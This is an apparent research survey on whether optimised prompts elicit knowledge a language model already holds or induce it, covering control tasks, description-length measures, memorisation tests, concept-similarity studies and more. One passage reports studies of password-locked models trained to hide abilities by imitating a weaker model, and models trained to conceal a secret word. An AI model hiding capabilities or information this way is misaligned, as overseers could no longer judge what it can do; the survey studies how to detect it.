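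A longer prompt dilutes the attention the question receives, because in a model with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary, no token can attract more than a limited amount of attention relative to the others. Yu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long prompt makes the model give almost the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. The theorem guarantees only that such a length exists for each model, and that length may be far greater than the few thousand words of a typical optimised prompt.

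When an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average loss per token. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct text before it. After a page of French, for example, a model will predict more French even without the instruction "reply in French". That instruction still affects every sentence of a long reply, because it changes how the reply begins. A short prompt can therefore determine a long answer even though it has little direct influence on the later tokens.

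Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard. Their proof translates any 3-SAT problem into a search for a prompt. Solving a 3-SAT problem means determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A method that always found the best prompt quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody has found a method that can do that, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard even for a task with a single question and answer.

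Like many hardness results, this one concerns the worst case. The proof builds a special Transformer for each 3-SAT problem, and prompts for ordinary language models may be much easier to find. The theorem is consistent with the fact that gradient search and GEPA often find good prompts. But it implies that no fast optimiser can be guaranteed to find the best prompt in every case, unless 3-SAT and the other problems in NP can also be solved quickly.

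### What follows when a search fails

Even a search that tries every prompt of a given length can miss what a model encodes if that length is too short. In the coin experiment, the networks had trained on coins of every bias, including 0.2, yet none of the 64 six-toss hard prefixes gave the best possible predictions for the 0.2 coin. By Laplace's formula, the ideal predictor's starting estimate after six tosses must be a multiple of 1/8, and the nearest to 0.2 are 0.125 and 0.25. A soft prompt of the same length succeeded, and a longer hard prompt would also have brought the ideal predictor close. A claim that "no prompt works" is therefore incomplete without the type and length of the prompts tried.

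When AutoPrompt or GEPA fails on a language model, the optimiser may have missed a better prompt. Limited data also makes the best prompt harder to identify. Wenliang and colleagues ran more than 250,000 exhaustive searches on coin-like tasks and found that, with a finite sample of the task, the search often missed the theoretically best prompt. In some settings, a larger sample even made the right choice less likely. Many prompts had nearly the same loss, so these mistakes barely reduced performance, but they matter more to a researcher who wants to interpret the winning prompt.

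Extractable knowledge is defined relative to a search method and its budget, so a failed search shows only what that method couldn't extract within that budget. The failure becomes evidence about the model itself when there are independent reasons to expect success. If the same search with the same budget finds good prompts for similar tasks that the model can certainly do, a failure suggests that the model lacks something those tasks don't need. The two-coin result is convincing instead because the theory explains why ordinary tokens can't produce the mixture, and because longer soft prompts also failed.

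Even then, the missing part may be narrow. The pretrained networks could predict either of the two coins, but they lacked a way to give both coins equal probability and rule out every bias in between. Fine-tuning fixed this, but that doesn't show that the networks had already encoded the mixture, because changing the weights can add structure as well as reveal it.

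## Which tests show whether structure was elicited or induced?

No single test always shows whether a prompt that raises a model's score elicited knowledge or induced the right answers. Researchers repeat the prompt search with random labels, measure how much information an improvement requires, experiment on models whose knowledge they control, and alter models' activations. These tests can fail in different ways, so a result is much more convincing when several agree.

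### Random labels

Probes have the same problem as prompts. A probe that correctly labels words as nouns or verbs may read the label from the model's activations, or it may have learned from its own training data which words are nouns. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) still lists this among the main challenges for supervised probes.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019, which they called a control task. The experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the probe again. Nothing the model learned in training predicts the random labels, so any accuracy on them should come from the probe itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

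$$\Delta=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

*Probing via Prompting* applies this check to a trained prefix for GPT-2, with 200 vectors at every layer. The real task was to name a word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word had a randomly chosen part of speech.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Selectivity (points) | Untrained GPT-2, real labels | Untrained GPT-2, random labels |
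|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The prefix is the least trustworthy of the three methods by selectivity, but the most trustworthy when tested on an untrained GPT-2. On that model, it barely beat always giving the most common label (12.6%), while both probes learned a good deal by themselves.

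The tests disagree because control tasks are based on the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, but it also depends on whether the model has been trained. The prefix's accuracy on random labels fell from 74.5% to 7.7% when GPT-2's weights were random instead of trained. Trained GPT-2 probably makes words easy to tell apart, so the prefix can attach an arbitrary label to each one.

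The 74.5% figure is worrying for prompt optimisation because GPT-2 can't have learned the random labels in training, so the prefix must have induced them, and it needed a trained model to do so. Testing a prompt on an untrained model can therefore greatly understate its ability to induce structure. However, this prefix is far larger than most soft prompts, and a short hard prompt could not hold so many labels.

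Selectivity also doesn't measure how much of a score the prompt elicited, because a prefix that could memorise labels may not do so when the model already supplies the right ones.

The random-label control needs some adjustment for facts. Words recur, so a prefix can learn a word's random label from one sentence and use it in another. But if each person appears only once, learning a random birthplace for Dante doesn't help to predict anyone else's, so a prompt trained on shuffled birthplaces can do little better on new people than favour the most common cities. Shuffled answers show how much of a score comes from answer frequencies. They don't show how much comes from clues in names, such as "football" pointing to FIFA, because shuffling breaks that connection. Researchers can use the same control for conceptual structure by shuffling the human judgements that a prompt has to match.

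### How much information an improvement takes

If a small amount of information greatly improves a model's answers to many new questions, that information can't contain all the answers, so the model must supply much of what it takes to produce them. Similarly, you can ask a French speaker to translate a sentence into French in a few words, but someone who doesn't speak French would also need a dictionary and a grammar.

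Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure of whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it. Teaching is the counterpart of inducing with a prompt. The measure is based on an imagined sender, who has a list of questions and answers, and a receiver, who has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the model. The sender transmits each answer in a code that gives likelier answers shorter messages, so an answer with probability $P$ under the model takes $-\log_2 P$ bits. After each answer, both copies train on it in the same way, and later answers usually take fewer bits.

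The total length of the messages is the description length, MDL. Some of it is unavoidable because even the fully trained model can't predict every answer. Subtracting that part gives the excess description length:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})$$

The first term is the MDL. Each $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode one answer using the model's weights just before it trains on that answer. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})$ is the average number of bits needed to encode a held-out answer using the final model. The EDL estimates how much information the model absorbed that also helps on new questions.

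Suppose an answer takes 3 bits before fine-tuning and 1 bit after training on 100 examples. If the model gets down to 1 bit after four examples, the sender transmits 4 × 3 + 96 × 1 = 108 bits. The final model would need 100 bits for 100 new answers, so the EDL is 8 bits. If the number of bits per answer instead falls steadily over all 100 examples, the sender transmits about 200 bits and the EDL is about 100. The improvement is the same in both cases, but the first looks much more like elicitation.

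Even a single example can have a large effect if it settles which of many possible tasks the user means. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer is right. But if the labels are random, the EDL is about zero however long the model trains, because memorising them doesn't help the model answer new questions.

In experiments with models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families, Donoway and colleagues report that the EDL per example falls as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits a capability, but first rises when fine-tuning teaches one. They also compared full fine-tuning with training small sets of added weights. The small sets began to perform worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation and at more than 1 bit in teaching. The reason for these thresholds is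 an open question.

The best support for the measure comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew beforehand. Teaching the model a relevant skill first, such as multiplication written with an operator, switched a task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. The amount of information at the threshold fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, the companion paper on the experiments, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

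A simpler approach is to limit how many weights can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), full fine-tuning can store about 3.95 bits per weight. At that rate, 100 weights hold about 400 bits, enough for about 50 answers, each chosen from 200 options. Even if all 32 bits of each weight were usable, 100 weights would hold only about 420 such answers. Gains on a broad test are therefore unlikely to come from facts stored in those weights.

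### Applying the measure to prompts

The EDL covers only fine-tuning, but *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) applies the same idea to a prompt, whose value is the description length it saves. For a set of held-out questions, the saving is

$$S(p)=\sum_i\big[\log_2 P(y_i\mid x_i,p)-\log_2 P(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

One can compare the number of bits a prompt saves with the number it can hold. AutoPrompt's five tokens hold at most 74 bits, so if they save 2,000 bits on new questions, they can't have stored the answers.

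But the saving may still come from a simple rule. Suppose a model starts with 200 equally likely answers, each taking 7.6 bits. If 60% of the answers are "French" and the rest are evenly spread, a prompt that says "usually French" reduces this to about 4.0 bits per question. Over 500 questions, it saves about 1,800 bits without the model recalling anything about the people. A short prompt with a large effect is therefore good evidence against a stored list of answers, but it doesn't rule out a good guess. Running the search on an untrained model helps here, because a short prompt should be enough to induce a rule like this there too.

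The number of bits also depends on how one measures it. A different training algorithm can give a different EDL for the same model and data. If every answer begins with "The answer is", learning that phrase can make the EDL per example fall at first, even when the model is being taught something new, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found that this kind of sequential coding typically gives estimates several times larger than a stricter method. Comparisons between models trained in the same way are therefore more reliable than any single number.

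### Texts that are longer than their prompts

For memorised texts, the length of the prompt can itself serve as a test. Optimised prompts can make a model produce almost any string, so the fact that some prompt produces a text shows very little. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text from the training data as memorised only if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. They divide the length of the text y by the length of the shortest such prompt x*:

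$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^{*}|}$$

This is the adversarial compression ratio. A 24-token quotation that needs an eight-token prompt has a ratio of 3.

The search uses GCG and starts with five random tokens. When it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one fewer token. When it fails, it adds five tokens and allows more steps.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the method on two sets of texts that the models could not have memorised: 100 random strings, and sentences from news articles published after the models' training. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text in either set. On Pythia-1.4B, it found shorter prompts for almost half of the famous quotations. It also found them for some Wikipedia sentences, mostly standard phrases that appear many times online, such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana."

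The method can also find texts that a model no longer produces from ordinary prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to remove some of the answers. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model completed none of those answers exactly, but many were still compressible.

These results are more convincing than the ratio alone, because token counts are a crude measure of information. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of ten freely chosen tokens can carry up to 156 bits. If ordinary English takes a model about 5 bits per token, a 12-token sentence takes only 60 bits. The prompt could therefore specify the whole sentence even though the ratio is above 1. The news articles suggest that GCG doesn't find such efficient codes, but a better search might.

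The ratio is useless for soft prompts. Kuratov and colleagues used a single vector to reproduce 1,568 tokens of fan fiction that the model had never seen, which would count as a ratio of 1,568. The ratio also doesn't help with facts like Dante's birthplace. If "Florence" is a single token, no prompt can be shorter, so the ratio can't exceed 1.

A high ratio doesn't always mean memorisation either, because a short instruction to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a long text that the model can compute without having memorised it. A low ratio is also inconclusive, because the search finds only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt.

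### Hidden abilities and secret words

Researchers can measure how often an elicitation method misses an ability by hiding one in a model and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

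Under one definition, a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The definition gives a clear answer in extreme cases like these, but not for a prompt with a few dozen dictionary entries.

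On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning elicited the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning could also unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

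However, results depend on how researchers hide the ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared password-locked models with a new kind of model that also had a hidden ability. Prompting recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adds a vector to the activations, did not. For programming, only fine-tuning recovered the new kind of model's hidden ability, so anyone relying on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program.

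Researchers can hide a piece of information in the same way. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the game's training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

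| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed by another model to trick it | 17.5% |
| Starting its reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is", before the game | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, best guess / five best guesses | 35% / 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess / five best guesses | 35% / 55% |

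The last two methods use the activations. A logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which tokens would rank highest at that layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

Direct questions never revealed the word, though the model clearly had information about it, since another model could guess the word from its hints. Internal methods did better, but they had an advantage when the researchers counted five guesses for each of ten responses, which allowed up to 50 different guesses. Still, 50 random guesses from the 1,000 nouns that Cywiński and colleagues chose from would find the word only 5% of the time, far below the observed 75%.

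The secret was a single word that the model needed for every hint, which probably makes it easier to find than an ordinary fact. Success on planted secrets shows that a method can work, but the method may fail at a quite different rate on knowledge that a model acquired naturally.

### Models that never read about a subject

The opposite approach is to create a model that lacks certain knowledge but is otherwise normal. This is a better control than a model with random weights, because it can still use hints in the prompt, such as the word "consecrated".

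In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents on biology that could be misused. The stronger of their two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data without clearly reducing the models' general knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed material.

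The filtered models' scores stayed low when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, and when it contained strings found by gradient search. Fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps, didn't close the gap to an ordinary model. But the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They could use the information but had not learned it, so in this case the prompt supplied the facts.

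O'Brien and colleagues also optimised changes to the activations of the prompt, using 32 separate questions. These changes were surprisingly effective when the models were given all the options of a multiple-choice question together, but not when they scored each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from these changes, a risk that also applies to prompt optimisation. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

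Removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone did not solve the problem. An optimised prompt could probably produce the same kind of gain in a model that lacks the relevant facts. Questions without answer options are therefore a safer test.

Few researchers can afford to train a separate large model for each question about knowledge. Filtering is also imperfect, and a filtered model may lack background vocabulary as well as facts, which would make it harder to prompt. A cheaper alternative is to use invented facts, such as those about TOFU's non-existent authors, or events that happened after a model was trained.

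### Skill neurons

If a prompt elicits a skill, the parts of the model that carry it out should have existed before the prompt search. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for such parts in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They use "neuron" to mean a single unit in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

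They trained soft prompts for seven tasks, including judging whether a review is positive. For each neuron, they averaged its activation at one of the prompt's vectors over all the training examples and used this average as a threshold. They interpreted an activation above the threshold for a new review as predicting a positive label, and any other activation as predicting a negative one. They counted a neuron that was consistently wrong as equally informative, because its predictions only had to be reversed.

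Single neurons don't always account for the model's full skill. On one sentiment task, the best neuron was 91.6% accurate, almost the same as the whole model with the soft prompt (91.8%). On another task, a combination of the best neurons reached only 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the model.

A neuron might contain the right information without affecting the answer, so Wang, Wen and colleagues added random noise to the activations of the most predictive neurons. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to randomly chosen neurons. It also fell more when they disturbed neurons that were predictive for similar tasks than when they disturbed those for different kinds of task, so the drop wasn't simply a general effect of noise.

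This still doesn't show that the skill came before the soft prompt, because the prompt might have created the activation pattern. Two further results suggest it did not. The neurons predicted the labels much better than chance even with randomly generated prompts and with ordinary, untuned prompts. Disturbing the neurons also harmed models adapted by two other methods, which trained different parameters but left the neurons' weights unchanged.

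The untuned prompts are the better evidence because no search had adapted them to the task, but they show only that some of the relevant information was already accessible. A soft prompt may combine that information in a new way, and layers with random weights can also produce useful activations. Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained RoBERTa would show how predictive its best neurons can be by chance.

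### Changing the name or the activations

The easiest causal test is to change the subject of the question and keep everything else the same. Suppose an optimised prompt makes a model answer "Florence" when asked where Dante was born. One can replace Dante with an invented Italian name. If the model still answers "Florence", the prompt probably favours that city for Italian names. If the answer changes, the name itself matters, though perhaps only because of how it sounds. Even an unchanged answer is not conclusive, because the model might recall Dante's birthplace and guess Florence for the invented person.

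A more direct test is to disturb the part of the model that links Dante to Florence. Researchers would first locate that part with an unoptimised prompt, then disturb it while running the optimised prompt. If the answer for Dante disappears while the answers for other people stay the same, the optimised prompt was probably using the existing link. A general preference for Florence would not easily explain that result.

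The facts that matter most here are difficult to locate because plain prompts fail to extract them. The researcher may have to use a probe or a longer passage instead. Some probes are also unsuitable for interventions. Bronzini and colleagues note that their main method only translates activations into concepts, so they needed a separate two-way version to test changes in the other direction.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the prompt induced the answer, because the model may have used another route to the same fact. A large disturbance may damage the answer just because it disrupts the whole computation. Disturbing an equal number of random neurons, as Wang, Wen and colleagues did, helps rule that out.

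### Comparing 100 facts one by one

Total scores from these controls are easy to misread. Suppose a manual prompt gets 35 of 100 facts right, and an optimised prompt gets 62, made up of the same 35 and 27 more. The same prompt search on an untrained copy of the model gets 20 right by using answer frequencies and other patterns in the training examples.

It is tempting to subtract the 20 from the 27 new answers and conclude that the prompt elicited seven facts. But some of the untrained model's correct answers may be among the 35 that the manual prompt already got right, or among the 38 that neither prompt did. The number of new answers without an explanation from training data is

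$$27-|N\cap U|$$

where N is the set of new answers and U the set that the untrained model gets right. The overlap can be anything from 0 to 20.

| New answers that the untrained model also gets right | New answers left to explain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 11 | 16 |
| 20 | 7 |

Only comparing individual facts shows which row applies. A random overlap would average about five (20% of 27). The actual overlap is likely to be larger, because the search on the trained model exploits the same patterns and its new answers will tend to include easy guesses.

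Suppose the overlap is 11. The other 16 facts need another explanation, but the prompt may not have elicited all of them, because the trained model may have used hints that the untrained one couldn't. The prompt may not have induced the 11 overlapping facts either, because the model may also know facts that are easy to guess. The same checks apply to the manual prompt's 35 correct answers, since a prompt that nobody optimised can also lead to lucky guesses.

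### A procedure for combining the tests

The cheaper checks should come first, because they may explain a result before anyone has to train a new model or examine its activations.

1. Define what the prompt is supposed to elicit, such as a list of facts or a skill. Fix the kind and length of the prompt, the number of examples and the search budget.
2. Set aside test items that neither the search nor the choice of the final prompt will use. Include some questions without answer options.
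3. Look for answers and hints in the prompt. If it is readable, delete them and test it again. If it is a soft prompt, estimate whether it could hold the answers, and try a shorter one.
4. Repeat the search with shuffled answers and on an untrained copy of the model. Also fit a simple classifier to the training examples, to find answers that names give away.
5. Compare the results for each item, and set aside those that any control also gets right. They may still be things that the model knows, but this experiment can't show it.
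6. Ask about the remaining items in several new wordings that no search has tuned and that don't hint at the answer. Replace the names with invented ones to see whether the model gives the same answers.
7. Run the same search on facts that the model can't have learned but that follow similar patterns, or on a model trained without the relevant data.
8. If the claim is about how the model produces its answers, locate the relevant neurons or activations with an untuned prompt and disturb them.
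9. If the search fails, try it on a model with a planted fact or ability before concluding that the knowledge is absent.

In the invented example, 16 new answers are left after the comparison with the untrained model. Suppose the simple classifier also predicts three of them, leaving 13. If the model gives nine of those in response to new wordings, but does not give them for similar invented names, those nine are good evidence of elicitation. The other four remain unresolved, because the optimised prompt may have supplied them or may be the only known prompt that extracts them.

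## Do prompts recover a stable structure of concepts?

Researchers have no correct answer to check against when they study how a model groups its concepts, so they infer the grouping from many judgements about which things are alike. Every reasonable question might reveal the same structure, or the structure might vary somewhat with the question, in which case the prompt accounts for part of what researchers find. They can test this by asking the same model about the same concepts in several ways.

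### Measuring concepts from answers

Psychologists have three common ways of doing this with people, and Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used all of them on people and on GPT-3. In feature listing, participants name properties of each thing, and raters then check every property against every thing. Two things count as similar if they share many features. A usual measure is

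$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{n_{ab}}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}}$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of features each thing has and $n_{ab}$ is the number they share. If a gecko and a lizard have eight features each and share six, their similarity is 0.75. In pairwise rating, participants simply say how similar two things are on a scale from 1 to 7.

The third task uses triplets. A participant sees a target word and picks which of two other words is closer to it in meaning. Each answer provides very little information, but an algorithm can combine thousands of them into an embedding, a map in which words with similar meanings lie close together.

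Take the target "cat" with the options "rat" and "meow". Suppose the current map puts "cat" 1 unit from "rat" and 3 units from "meow". Leaving out a small constant, the crowd-kernel method, a standard way to fit such maps, gives the probability of choosing "rat" as

$$P(\text{rat})=\frac{d(\text{cat},\text{meow})^2}{d(\text{cat},\text{rat})^2+d(\text{cat},\text{meow})^2}=\frac{9}{1+9}=0.9$$

If the participant answers "rat", the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the map hardly changes. If the answer is "meow", the loss is 2.30, so the algorithm moves "cat" towards "meow" and away from "rat". It repeats this for all the triplets, then uses the finished map to predict answers left out of the fitting.

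In the odd-one-out version, participants see three items and remove the one that fits least. A map can also be used to make this choice. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the usual rule of finding the most similar pair and rejecting the remaining item. If the similarities are 0.7 for cat and rat, 0.5 for cat and meow, and 0.1 for rat and meow, the odd one out is "meow". Random guessing gets a third of these questions right, compared with half in the version with a target.

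People may well disagree with the model about this triplet. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tentatively suggests, from a small set of examples, that people sometimes pair "cat" with "meow" by association, while language models more often pair "cat" with "rat" by type. Both are sensible readings of "similar". A prompt that said "choose the word that most often appears with the target" could therefore change the model's answer without changing its knowledge of cats.

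To compare two maps, researchers rotate, shift and rescale one until it fits the other as closely as possible, a procedure called Procrustes analysis. The share of variance that one map explains in the other is then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared distances left after fitting}}{\text{total squared spread of the human map}}$$

A map of concepts is a simplification even for people. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity judgements don't always behave like distances. In his best-known example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, but the distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions.

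### Three tasks with people and GPT-3

Suresh and colleagues chose 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as a hammer, an anvil, a cobra and a toad. For the human data, Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed the features in an earlier study, 18 people in the United States answered 3,600 triplets in English, and another ten rated all 435 pairs. The structures derived from the three datasets agreed well despite the differences in people and language. Features and triplets shared 96% of their variance, features and ratings 84%, and triplets and ratings 72%.

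GPT-3 did the same tasks. For feature listing, it produced 580 distinct features, then answered yes or no to whether each of the 30 things had each feature. The table shows how much of the variance in the human structures each GPT-3 structure explained.

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
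| Pairwise ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also explained less than half of the variance in its own features and triplets. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people draw on a common conceptual "core" across tasks, but that a language model may not have one, because it computes each word's representation from the surrounding text.

That claim is stronger than the results support. GPT-3's features and triplets shared 72% of their variance, the same as the lowest of the three human figures. Most of the disagreement comes from a single task, pairwise rating, and GPT-3 may have been bad at rating rather than inconsistent in its concepts of reptiles. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's failure may reflect the phrasing of a question rather than a lack of ability. In one of its examples, GPT-4 counted the letters in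 a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A model biased towards some numbers on a seven-point scale would produce a distorted map of its concepts even if the concepts were stable.

Noise can have a similar effect. The human ratings averaged ten people's answers and would have been less reliable with fewer. If two tasks measure exactly the same structure with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, their results can share only about 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of their variance. Researchers comparing tasks should therefore first repeat each task to check how consistent its results are.

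The human agreement may also look better than it is, because tools and reptiles are easy to tell apart. Of the 435 pairs, 225 combine a tool with a reptile. Suppose the distances for these pairs average 3 and the others average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. A map that only separated tools from reptiles would then explain about 92% of the variance. These distances are invented, but the human maps did separate the two groups strongly and showed much less structure within them. A test with many overlapping categories would be harder for both people and models.

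Asking some of the models to reason step by step brought their structures closer to the human ones, but agreement between tasks improved for only some models and remained well below the human level. Suresh and colleagues mention that specialised prompting might increase alignment with people, but they wanted to know how stable the concepts were without it. They did not optimise any prompts.

### Concepts from descriptions

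Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built KPPO, seem to find the opposite in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B a description of an object and asked for the word, starting the prompt with examples of other descriptions and their words. They then compared the activations that the descriptions produced to calculate how similar each concept was to every other.

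The model named 79.5% of the objects correctly after one demonstration and 89.5% after 24. Over the same range, the correlation between its similarity structure and the structure from 120 demonstrations rose from 0.800 to 0.970. Since the demonstrations were about other objects, the arrangement of concepts seems to depend fairly little on which examples the prompt contains.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying. They included the exact description being tested in the prompt, but paired it with a meaningless label such as a random string. When this was the only demonstration, the model repeated the label. As they added correct demonstrations for other objects, the model increasingly ignored the label and gave the proper word. The correct demonstrations showed only what kind of answer to give and didn't contain that word, so it must have come from the model.

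The same activations predicted human judgements in two tasks. Their similarities correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of word pairs in SimLex-999, a standard test, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. On odd-one-out questions from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects, they predicted 52.4% of people's choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText and 33.3% for guessing. People made those choices from pictures, which may partly explain the modest score.

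This is good evidence that the model has a structure that stays stable when the context changes, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Suresh and colleagues, because the demonstrations varied while the task stayed the same. The comparisons with people used activations, so they don't show whether the model would answer consistently when asked to rate pairs and then to judge triplets. A model could have a stable internal structure and still use it badly in some tasks.

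### Triplets from 77 models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested far more models. Three of the researchers, including Suresh, also worked on the 2023 study. The team chose 128 objects from THINGS, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and collected 35,000 triplet answers from each of 77 open-weight models, more than the 26,900 or so they had estimated would be enough for a reliable map. They then fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's answers and compared it with one that other researchers had made from the human judgements.

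Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) was the strongest predictor of a close match. It was associated with an increase of about 0.13 in R², with other differences held constant. Larger models also matched more closely on average, but size explained little once the regression included factors such as network width. The results were similar for 213 words about emotions.

Instruction tuning may rearrange a model's concepts, or it may only help the model follow the instruction to pick the more similar word. Models that scored well on a separate test of following instructions also tended to match people better (the correlation was 0.68), which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Prompt optimisation could help distinguish the two. If an optimised prompt made an untuned model produce the same structure as its tuned version, on concepts that weren't used to optimise the prompt,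 the untuned model probably already had that structure.

Models with higher scores on general benchmarks usually matched people's similarity judgments better. The correlation was 0.74 for BigBenchHard and 0.71 for MMLU, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. But some open models with much lower benchmark scores matched people more closely than GPT-5.4 did, and even FastText did notably well. A model's similarity judgments may be sensible but differ from the average person's, so a lower match doesn't necessarily mean a worse structure.

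Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that triplets capture only one facet of what a model knows about meaning. Their results therefore can't show whether the same model would agree with itself in another task. A good match with people in each task doesn't guarantee it either. Suppose two of a model's structures each share 51% of their variance with the human one. For ordinary correlations, the lowest possible correlation between the two is

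$$r_{12}\geq r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}=0.51-0.49=0.02$$

The two structures could each match a different part of the human structure and have almost nothing in common, so researchers need to compare them directly.

### Associations, definitions and categories

*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* compares several kinds of answer from the same model, though it doesn't measure similarity. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built word networks for people, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, starting from about 12,000 cue words. Each network has three layers. The first links "doctor" to words it brings to mind, such as "hospital". The second links it to words in its definition, and the third to broader and narrower categories, synonyms and opposites.

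The researchers then used an algorithm that merges layers when this loses little information. For people, it kept all three layers separate. For both models, it merged associations with categories and kept definitions separate. Abramski and colleagues suggest that the models lack some human-like knowledge of categories.

A model could have both this problem and the one found in 2023, even though GPT-3's structures agreed too little and these agree too much. The 2023 study compared ratings and triplets, which should agree because both are supposed to measure similarity. This one compared associations and categories, which should not agree because they are different relations. "Doctor" brings "hospital" to mind, but a doctor isn't a kind of hospital.

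The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because only the associations came from ordinary participants. The definitions and categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by experts. These two "human" layers may differ from the associations partly because specialists wrote them for another purpose, whereas each model produced all three of its own layers. A word in Mistral's category layer also has 18 links on average, compared with 6 in WordNet, so Mistral may have listed loosely related words that WordNet's stricter categories exclude. A fairer test would ask ordinary people for categories and definitions too.

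None of these studies repeats the three tasks of 2023 on a current model, so they don't show whether the original finding still holds. Newer models are likely to do much better than GPT-3 at pairwise rating, but better ratings alone wouldn't establish that the structures agree. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) is closer in design. It collects both forced choices and free associations from the same models, with 126 runs per cue word for the associations, and compares them with the models' activations. But it uses fixed prompts, so it can't show what optimisation would add.

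### Learned tokens for a concept

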